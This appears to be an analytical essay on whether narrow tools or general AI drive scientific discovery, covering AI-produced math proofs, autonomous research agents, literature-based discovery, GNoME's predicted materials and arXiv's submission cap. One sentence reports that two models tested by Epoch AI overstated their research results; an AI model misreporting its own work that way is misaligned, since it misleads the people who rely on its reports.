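The two features were good grooming and a heavy or round face, and judges released defendants with either one more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best and worst groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the heaviest and lightest faces. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either effect. In an experiment, volunteers playing the judge also chose jail more often for faces altered to look less groomed or less heavy, but Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have shown that these features cause judges' decisions.

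"The algorithm discovers, and people name that discovery," they write. Here a narrow tool contributed to the question as well as the answer, and the people who named the discovery were not experts. They supplied the general abilities the tool lacked, ordinary perception and language, which can be hired cheaply. However, two economists had already decided that judges' decisions were worth studying, and had chosen the data and the outcome to predict. The procedure suits questions of the form "what else influences this?", and it requires an outcome that is predictable from rich data.

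### What solvers do with supplied problems

Mathematics best shows how far AI can get when people supply the problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems, a few weeks after its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Almost every result came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

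*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% come with a complete proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

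A system that takes a stated problem, works for a few hours and returns a proof is a bounded tool, whatever else the same model can do. People had stated these problems over many decades, and stating one can be a major achievement. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that a certain kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002 and won one of the top prizes in computer science largely for posing it. Researchers spent two decades working out what would follow if it were true.

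Still, the model did some framing of its own. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture. She said the proof introduces a completely new kind of code, "some alien craziness", where experts had expected something more natural. Another manuscript is about whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The question had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model's proof doesn't need one. The model replaced an intermediate goal that people had set with a different one. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the model changed the representation, while people fixed the problem and the evaluator.

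RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary on whether language models can make discoveries, argued that correct results are fairly easy to produce but interesting and important ones are hard to find. It doubted that AI would make an indisputable breakthrough any time soon, but one came with this release within 16 months. The distinction between correct and important results holds up better, since the model's most celebrated result restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, a problem mathematicians had known was important for more than a century.

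Moshkovitz suggested that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, with AI helping to check and carry out those ideas. But new questions often come from understanding old proofs, and Moshkovitz thought this proof was almost impossible to read without AI help. According to TechSpot, mathematicians who object to research with closed models say it puts results ahead of understanding. To keep choosing the problems, people will need explanations as well as proofs.

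### When part of the problem is missing

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, gave models a goal and a way of measuring success, but no method. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In that technique, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested had never seen the SDPO paper, and they could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

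The comparison is harsh, because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked. Most researchers with the same goal and budget would probably have failed to match it too. But the result complicates the claim that solvers only need somebody to state the problem, because these models had a clear goal and a score but lacked a good idea.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the score. They gave AI agents the central questions of two strong papers that were not yet public, one question per agent. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. Each paper's original authors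 then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering almost without help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first hypotheses were close to the human authors' own. But the agents then tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, treated the failures as conclusive and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else.

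Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the choice of model doesn't seem to explain them. The study tests the smaller framing decisions that come after choosing a question, such as what evidence would settle it and when to start again. It doesn't test the choice itself, because people supplied the questions.

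*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, all three of whom worked on the study, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The contrast between hundreds of proofs and two rejected papers fits this description. A plausible cause is that developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can score the attempts. But the proofs came from an unreleased model and the papers from public ones, and Epoch's models did badly on a task that had a score. The gap might also close quickly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents. With only two papers, both bad, the team couldn't tell whether the reviewers were judging quality or just rejecting everything.

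### Questions written by AI

Several groups have used AI to propose research ideas. In the best-known controlled study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing and generated others on the same topics with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventy-nine researchers scored the ideas without knowing where they came from. On average, they rated the AI's ideas more novel, at about 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the human ideas.

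The same three then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of the ideas, assigned at random. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work, and reviewers scored the resulting short papers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) reports that scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on every measure. This closed the AI's lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The model is long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. But the drop is still a reason to distrust any study that judges research questions before somebody has tried to answer them.

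The system in Fujimura (2026), *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, does go from question to finished paper. A coding agent looks for problems in other fields that recent technology might help with, screens the candidates for common faults and gets a critique from a different model. Fujimura reports all five runs, each of which produced a complete paper on a laptop without research input from people. Outside AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the standard of a workshop, which is below that of a main conference. But AI reviewers are a weak test, since one of the tools Kirgis and colleagues used recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts later rejected. People also still had a large influence. Over 13 development runs, the agent's choice of topics varied greatly with how Fujimura worded the one or two sentences describing the research area.

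Anthropic made a stronger claim in June 2026. According to The Decoder, the company said that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in work that its model Claude was doing between major paradigm shifts. The figure is hard to interpret because it gives the choice of a project the same weight as the choice of which experiment to run next. The few decisions that people made may be the ones on which the others depended.

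Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test: train a system only on what people knew in 1911, and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The test's difficulty would depend heavily on the instructions. Einstein had seen by 1907 that Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity, and that a person in free fall feels no weight. After he explained the problem in lectures at Göttingen in 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert came close to the final equations within months. So a system told to find a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, starting from free fall, would already have been given much of Einstein's contribution. To test whether it could formulate the problem itself, the examiners would have to give it the physics of 1911 and ask what was wrong with it. Success would show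 that AI can frame problems at the highest level, but failure would matter less for medicine or energy, where most useful work doesn't require such a revolution.

### A lasting human role or a bottleneck

If people will always choose and frame research problems, narrow tools may be all they need. Alternatively, relying on people to make these choices may become the bottleneck, which only general AI could remove.

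Jones's formula gives some support to the optimistic reading. Suppose that choosing and framing problems takes 5% of a field's research spending, and that machines become infinitely good at everything else. At θ = −1, the limit on the speed-up is 400 times if the field spends all its savings on hiring more people to choose problems, and 20 times if it hires nobody. The 5% is only a guess, and no machine will be infinitely good at clinical trials. But if the share is anywhere near that small, relying on humans to choose problems doesn't rule out a tenfold gain.

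In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model a research team's productivity as the product of four terms: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. A tenfold improvement in testing therefore gives ten times the output even if the questions get no better, and a team that chooses questions half as well gets half as much from the same ideas, designs and testing. They expect human judgment to remain necessary for about the next ten years, but this is an assumption of their model, not a finding.

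People also already have many problems to work on. Nobody needs an AI to suggest curing Alzheimer's disease, and OpenAI's model left some 3,600 of its mathematics problems without a result. Large aims that have been turned into problems a tool can work on are scarcer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. A tool can generate candidate materials with almost any property that a scientist specifies, but somebody has to judge whether the real obstacle is how well the material conducts ions, how stable it is where it touches the electrodes, or whether a factory can make it. That judgment may change after every round of experiments, so people cannot just define the problem at the start. The questions that begin with a surprise also come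 up during the work.

Tools can also make people's choices worse. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.6%. They attribute this to a preference for problems with plenty of data and an easy measure of success. The shrinkage is modest, and a correlation can't prove that the tools caused it. But it is a drawback of giving scientists better narrow tools, and funders who adopted that plan would have to pay for work on problems that the tools don't suit.

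General AI would remove the bottleneck only if it chose problems better than people do, or found many more good ones. Finding more looks easier, since a company can run millions of copies of a model, but the copies may produce similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two fields of natural science, and the answers converged on similar ideas. Si and colleagues had the same problem in 2024, when about 95% of the 4,000 ideas they generated on each topic were duplicates. Better training might fix this, but until it does, a million copies will produce far fewer new questions than a million scientists with different educations and laboratories.

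## Combining knowledge from distant fields

Many arguments for general AI, including Amodei's, depend on *recombination*, which means joining old ideas into new ones, often from fields that have little contact. Each researcher knows a shrinking share of what is known, so a system that had read everything might find links that no person could. But finding those links may require only a good search and someone to check the results, rather than general intelligence.

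### The size of the search

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a theory of economic growth on this account of discovery. He compared research to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones, then use the successful crosses as parents for new ones.

Researchers can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs from *n* ideas. With 1,000 ideas, that gives 499,500 pairs, and there are about 166 million triples. If one pair in a thousand produced a usable idea, there would be about 500 more ideas, and the new total of about 1,500 would form over 1.1 million pairs. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by the ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into something usable than by the ability to generate them.

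A computer can list all 499,500 pairs in under a second without any intelligence. Examining them at one a day would take a researcher almost 1,400 years, so skill is needed to choose which ones to examine.

Testing more combinations of ideas is a poor substitute for choosing better ones to test. Charles Jones later added Weitzman's combinations to an older model in which researchers draw ideas at random and keep the best. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. Drawing a thousand times as many ideas therefore gets researchers only about 1.5 times as far above the average. More draws would help more if extreme successes are more common than a bell curve implies, but nobody knows the true distribution.

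### Evidence that unusual combinations matter

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often the pair occurred across all papers with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. They called a paper conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in most papers, and novel if at least a tenth of its pairs occurred less often than expected by chance. They counted a paper as a "hit" if it was in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

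| Hits per 100 papers | Some rare pairs | Few or no rare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The best mix was very familiar work with a small unusual element. But only about 7% of papers had this mix, so about seven in eight hits came from papers without it. Teams also made unusual combinations more often than individuals did, with rare pairs in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors and 36.1% of single-author papers. So people already get some of the benefit by working together.

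In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) used a model to predict which keywords and which cited journals would appear together in the next year's papers. The model distinguished real keyword combinations from random ones more than 95% of the time, which suggests that most research stays close to earlier work. Biomedical papers with the most surprising mix of cited journals, as measured by the model, were four times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. Those with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely, and those surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, with nearly half of them reaching the top 10%.

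Papers published furthest from their authors' usual fields were 3.5 times as likely to be hits, and this distance predicted success better than a varied career or a mixed team did. In one of Shi and Evans's examples, a paper by Stephen Altschul and others, the distant idea brought into biology was a narrow tool, a computer program for searching protein and DNA databases. The paper ranked in the 97th percentile for surprising journals but only the 15th for surprising keywords, and became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time.

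Citations are a crude measure of a paper's value because they count attention, including criticism and acknowledgments that a program was used. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had surprising keywords but cited a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans suspect that prize committees undervalue work from outside their field, but citation counts could equally overstate its value.

The larger problem is that both studies include only published papers. If an unusual project is five times as likely as an ordinary one to be a hit once published, but only a fifth as likely to be published, its overall chance of being a hit is the same. Unusual combinations may also come from people who would have done well anyway. Earlier findings also conflict. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* describes a Dutch study in which interdisciplinary physics programmes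 had less impact than those at the core of the subject. There is good evidence that successful science often contains an unusual combination, but much weaker evidence that producing more of them, by any method, would produce more success.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago who was not a physician, found a new medical hypothesis by comparing the titles of articles. It concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. His search, as *EpiphaNet* and *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describe it, went roughly like this:

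1. He looked through the literature on Raynaud's and found reports that patients' blood was unusually thick, with stiff red cells and platelets that clumped easily.
2. He searched for the same properties of blood in articles that did not mention Raynaud's. Some of these reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner, red cells more flexible and platelets less likely to clump.
3. He checked whether anyone had connected fish oil with Raynaud's in print, and nobody had.

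One literature linked fish oil (A) to the state of the blood (B), and another linked the state of the blood to the disease (C). Swanson's argument drew on 25 articles about the first link and 34 about the second, and the articles' citations did not connect the two groups.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Among patients with the primary form of the condition, which is not caused by another disease, 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil stopped having attacks in the cold tests. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive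 Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his method. The trial was small, its results were near the usual threshold for significance, and little further research followed. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only one later clinical study, a negative one in patients who also had a rare blood disorder.

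Even so, the case is strong evidence against the idea that connecting two fields requires mastery of both. The procedure was narrow, starting from one disease and ending with one hypothesis. Swanson used it again to link magnesium with migraine, and he and Neil Smalheiser later automated part of it in a program called Arrowsmith.

The difficulty appears when a computer runs the procedure without guidance. Wren built a network of about 113,000 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms from 12.9 million medical records, and linked any two that occurred in the same record. Almost every term was connected to almost every other through some intermediate term, such as "blood", which appears in 17.5% of the records. When he ranked the terms related to Raynaud's by the number of intermediates they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. A measure that favoured specific links over vague ones ranked it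 even lower, at 1,512th.

Later narrow tools did better. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* reports an experiment that used only records from before 1986. Under the better of two ranking rules, fish oil rose from 128th to 45th when the tool used a classifier trained to discard useless intermediates and allowed only certain kinds of term. A research group could look into 45 candidates, but hardly 1,000. However, the developers already knew the answer, and Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, points out that people almost always test such systems on Swanson's discoveries, which is weak evidence that the systems can make new ones.

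Arrowsmith still required a good deal of human judgment. People compiled its list of several thousand words to ignore, and users chose which categories to search, such as dietary factors. Somebody also had to read the articles to check that the effects were in the right direction, because two terms can occur together whether fish oil thickens blood or thins it. Then somebody had to decide whether the effect was likely to be large enough, and the treatment safe enough, to justify a trial. A language model can now do most of the reading. The decision about the trial draws on wider knowledge, but it is one decision at the end of a long search, and physicians routinely make similar ones.

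Some famous connections could not have been made earlier just by reading the existing literature. Amodei's example is the 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR and its use in gene editing. Biologists first reported the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but only in 2007 did an experiment show that they were part of an immune system. For most of the 25 years, even a well-informed reader could not have confidently made the link, because the necessary facts were not yet known. Faster experiments might have helped more than the ability to think across more fields.

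### Recent systems that search across fields

Large language models have broader knowledge than Arrowsmith or any person, and several groups have used them to propose links between fields. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2026) reports the largest test, of a system called SciMuse. SciMuse has a map of 123,128 scientific concepts, which links two concepts if they appear together in any of 58 million papers. It uses two scientists' recent work to suggest a project they could do together, and OpenAI's GPT-4 writes up the suggestion. At Germany's Max Planck Society, 110 research group leaders rated how interesting 4,451 of these ideas were, from 1 to 5.

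The average rating was 2.4 and the most common was 1, but a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. Giving GPT-4 a pair of concepts from the map didn't improve the ratings. Ideas based on pairs that the system predicted would attract citations averaged 2.35, those based on random pairs 2.45, and those based only on the titles of the scientists' papers 2.41. Ideas that joined researchers whose work was further apart got lower ratings. This may be because the raters preferred their own subject, and a more distant partner took the project further from it.

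In a smaller comparison with six of the raters, ideas from the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 2.58 and ideas from experienced PhD students averaged 2.47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had ten minutes for each idea and no internet access, so they might well have done better under normal conditions.

A very narrow tool did help with choosing ideas. Gu and Krenn trained a small neural network on the ratings, using 25 features of the map and none of the text. The raters had given a 4 or 5 to about half of the ideas it ranked first, twice the usual rate. This kind of selection is scarce according to Weitzman's argument, but a scientist's interest in an idea doesn't mean an experiment will succeed.

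*Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Retrieval and Synthesis* (Volkova, Bautista and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the general model Gemini 2.0. The co-scientist proposed existing drugs that inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory and new targets for treating liver fibrosis, which also passed laboratory tests. These results favour broad models over narrow ones as a source of hypotheses. But the paper classes the co-scientist among systems that work mainly within one scientific domain, so these successes are little evidence of whether AI can combine knowledge from distant fields.

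Their own system, BioSage, does search across fields, and it beat plain language models and simpler retrieval systems by 13% to 21% on tests of scientific questions. One test has 116 multiple-choice questions about biology and AI, which another model generated from published papers. The answers to these questions were therefore already in print, whereas the answer to Swanson's was not. The test can show that a system finds knowledge in two fields, but not that it can make a new connection between them.

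### Whether narrow tools narrow science

The analysis of 41.3 million papers that Bisht and colleagues cited as a warning about AI tools comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Scientists who used AI published more, received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by having a language model place each paper in an abstract space based on its title and summary, with similar papers close together. The shrinkage that Bisht and colleagues cited means that batches of papers that used AI covered 4.6% less of this space than batches that did not. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that people were working on the same popular topic without engaging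 with each other.

The study compares papers that used AI, only 0.75% of the total, with the rest. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might cluster in the same way. So the study shows that research using AI is concentrated, but not that science as a whole is narrower than it would have been without AI.

Most of the AI in their data was narrow, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in tables. Its use clustered in topics where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. Tools that have to learn from examples are no use where there are few, so narrow AI probably causes some of the concentration. But a preliminary analysis of the years since large language models arrived found a similar pattern, and those models also tend to converge on the same hypotheses when asked for new ones. The University of Chicago's *The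 Thrill of Surprise*, a page about the project, attributes the concentration to incentives that push scientists to improve on what they already know, and general AI would not change those incentives.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls AI's net effect on creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to search near existing knowledge and harder to search far from it. AlphaFold is a narrow tool that drew research towards less-studied proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures in July 2021, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Most tools in Hao and colleagues' data needed plentiful data from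 the field where scientists used them, whereas AlphaFold learned from well-studied proteins and supplied data about neglected ones. Funders who worry about narrowing could favour tools that, like AlphaFold, supply data about neglected subjects. However, Hill and Stein found no evidence that early drug development had moved towards the newly accessible proteins.

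## Whether people can integrate what specialist tools produce

A correct prediction from a tool like AlphaFold can lead to a cure only after someone decides what to do with it. Critics of general AI usually argue that people can make these decisions, because scientists already have general intelligence and can combine the outputs of narrow tools, as they have long done with microscopes and statistical software.

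This work, *integration*, covers most of what a scientist does between one tool and the next. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era*, list the jobs involved, which come down to four steps:

1. Choose a tool and put the problem into a form it accepts.
2. Check the output and, if it is wrong, find out why.
3. Reconcile it with other tools' outputs and with existing knowledge.
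4. Decide what to do next.

People can even misjudge which tool to use. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, but better tools don't make programmers better at judging their own speed. Agrawal and colleagues expect the gains from AI in science to depend on how many scientists are expert at using it.

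Reconciling outputs gets harder as the number of tools grows. Five tools that bear on one question give 10 pairs of outputs that might conflict, and 20 tools give 190. Zheng and colleagues think this kind of coordination is already a bottleneck, but they are presenting a system that would take it over, so they have an interest in saying so.

### The burden of knowledge

People may also be becoming less suited to integration. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that because everyone is born knowing nothing, each generation must study for longer or learn a narrower field as knowledge grows. People with narrow fields then have to work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the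 world who did.

Jones looked for this burden in 2.1 million American patents granted from 1975 to 1999:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors who worked alone became more specialised. The chance that they changed field between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

Team size rose in all 36 fields of technology studied. Teams were also larger where there was more to know, as measured by the number of earlier patents each invention built on, directly or indirectly. Drug patents listed an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

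The evidence on age is weaker. Jones found birth dates on a public website for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample. Inventors started at about 29 in nearly every field, regardless of how much there was to learn. He argues that people avoid careers that need longer training for the same reward, so in fields with more to learn they specialise more instead. This is plausible, but it means that starting age doesn't indicate which fields have more to learn.

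A better test came from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which exposed Western mathematicians to decades of Soviet work. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found in 2016 that teams grew more after the collapse in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. Email and cheap travel could also have made teams larger, but they would have affected the other subfields too.

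*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), by Ryan Hill, Jones and others, examined millions of papers and patents and found that new work had less impact the further researchers moved from their earlier work. This penalty had grown over five decades. Shi and Evans had found that papers published far from their authors' usual fields had more impact. The two teams measured distance differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

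The burden of knowledge can also get lighter. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found in 2011 that physicists did their Nobel-winning work at younger ages during the quantum revolution of the early 20th century, when a new theory made much of the older training unnecessary. Their ages rose again afterwards.

The burden of knowledge supports both sides of the dispute about AI. If each scientist knows a shrinking share of the relevant science, fewer people can check a chain of tools from end to end. Jones has since suggested that AI's capacity to bring wide-ranging knowledge together may be "an essential advantage". But a narrow tool contains knowledge that its users no longer have to learn. A biologist can use AlphaFold's structures without years of training in X-ray crystallography, and can spend those years on a second field. This only works if the tool is reliable, because a user who must know crystallography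 to catch its mistakes saves very little time.

### A thousand candidates

Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 compounds and an expert needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all takes 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the tool could produce another 1,000 overnight. If ten of the compounds are good, finding each good one takes an average of 200 hours. In general, the expert time needed per useful result is the time per check divided by the share of outputs that are good, so a tool that is right half the time requires only four hours of checking per success.

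Another narrow tool can do some of the checking. If it rejects 95% of the bad compounds but also 10% of the good ones, about 59 remain for the expert, who can check them in three weeks. This requires no general intelligence, but it fails if both tools make the same mistakes.

### GNoME's materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and listed almost 400,000 of them as stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, checked only a small part of this output because a full check would have taken too long. They read 250 of the 2,047 entries in a public archive and picked ten at random from the main list of 384,870. At two hours per entry, one person would have needed about 385 working years to check the main list.

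They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. All ten random entries matched a known crystal type. About 11% of the main list contained highly radioactive elements, such as actinium and plutonium, which rules out most uses. Many other entries put two very similar metals in separate, fixed positions, but in a real crystal the two would almost certainly mix at random. The underlying calculations assume absolute zero, so they leave out entropy, which favours mixing when a material forms in a hot furnace.

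Cheetham and Seshadri spotted this fault without checking every candidate, by counting the types of symmetry in the whole list. The four most common types, all of which lack a centre of symmetry, made up about a third of the structures. Such types are rare among known crystals, but artificially ordering the metals produces them. So the arithmetic of 1,000 candidates exaggerates how hard it is to judge a tool, which takes a sample and some expertise, but not how hard it is to find the good candidates.

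Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examines 5,000 GNoME entries that DeepMind released to the public. Only 3.6% use a set of elements that also occurs in a crystal from the main experimental database since 1980, but 76.8% combine their elements in familiar proportions. GNoME mostly proposed new sets of elements in familiar proportions. Cheetham and Seshadri don't count a trivial extension of a known compound as new, but someone looking for a slightly better battery material might find one useful.

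Laboratory tests of similar predictions have gone badly. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds listed as stable or nearly stable in databases other than GNoME's. Three new compounds formed a predicted crystal structure, and a fourth compound formed a new structure different from the predicted one. Ten had elements mixed across positions that the prediction had kept separate. Two databases had predicted different structures for one of the three successes, and the team learned which was right only by making the compound.

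The team later searched the literature and found that three other compounds were already known. One of the databases had labelled one of them "theoretical". The same problem occurred on a larger scale at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. Its team reported 41 new compounds, but other chemists reanalysed the data and concluded that none were new. The team later reduced its count to 36 and made the much weaker claim that the targets had been new to its prediction platform.

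Di Gianluca and colleagues describe another group, led by Gautier, that searched one family of compounds that chemists understand well. The group chose 16 compounds and made 15 of them, all new. Expert knowledge of the family may explain this success, but a third group took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides and made none of its 15 candidates.

Tools that filter predictions have helped somewhat. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) used one to choose 16 targets from GNoME and two other databases. They made seven in three days, although six of those were already in the literature. The model in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) classified 347,833 of 554,054 GNoME structures as possible to make, based on structure alone. But it can't handle crystals in which elements mix, so it can't detect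 the fault that Cheetham and Seshadri found.

A model that predicts mixing from a compound's formula detects that fault better. It gave a probability of mixing above one half to nine of the ten mixed crystals in Di Gianluca's experiment, and 0.2 or less to the three new compounds. It also gave very low probabilities to several targets that failed by separating into different compounds instead. People who know why a tool fails can therefore build a simple check for that failure, but they have to find each kind of failure first.

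### The limit on submissions to arXiv

Scientific papers can also arrive faster than people can deal with them. Scientists post papers on the online archive arXiv, usually before peer review, and volunteers screen them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Almost 9,000 support tickets came with the September 2026 submissions. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures.

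Avasthi (2026) objected in a newsletter that human capacity, rather than the amount of science being done, now determines how much enters the scientific record. Under the new rules, even rejected papers count towards the submission limit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

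*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. But October is a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to tell whether the author cap works.

This case is evidence about people's capacity to absorb research, and only indirectly about narrow tools. Much of the growth comes from researchers using broad language models, so more general AI can worsen the integration problem as well as help with it.

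### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

Mathematicians have an advantage over chemists because a computer can check a proof. In the late 2000s, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1. They proposed that if such a polynomial always stays between 0 and 1 but varies appreciably, at least one variable must substantially influence its value, however many variables there are.

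This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind in the bits of its input. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until no bit matters much. The polynomial is then nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can roughly predict the quantum computer's answer. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

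Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup proved the conjecture using a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter version for other experts.

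In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but believed it because Lean had certified it and experts had worked through it. People still had to work out what the theorem meant, and some got it wrong. The theorem rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts already doubted, and it does not affect quantum code-breaking, but one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

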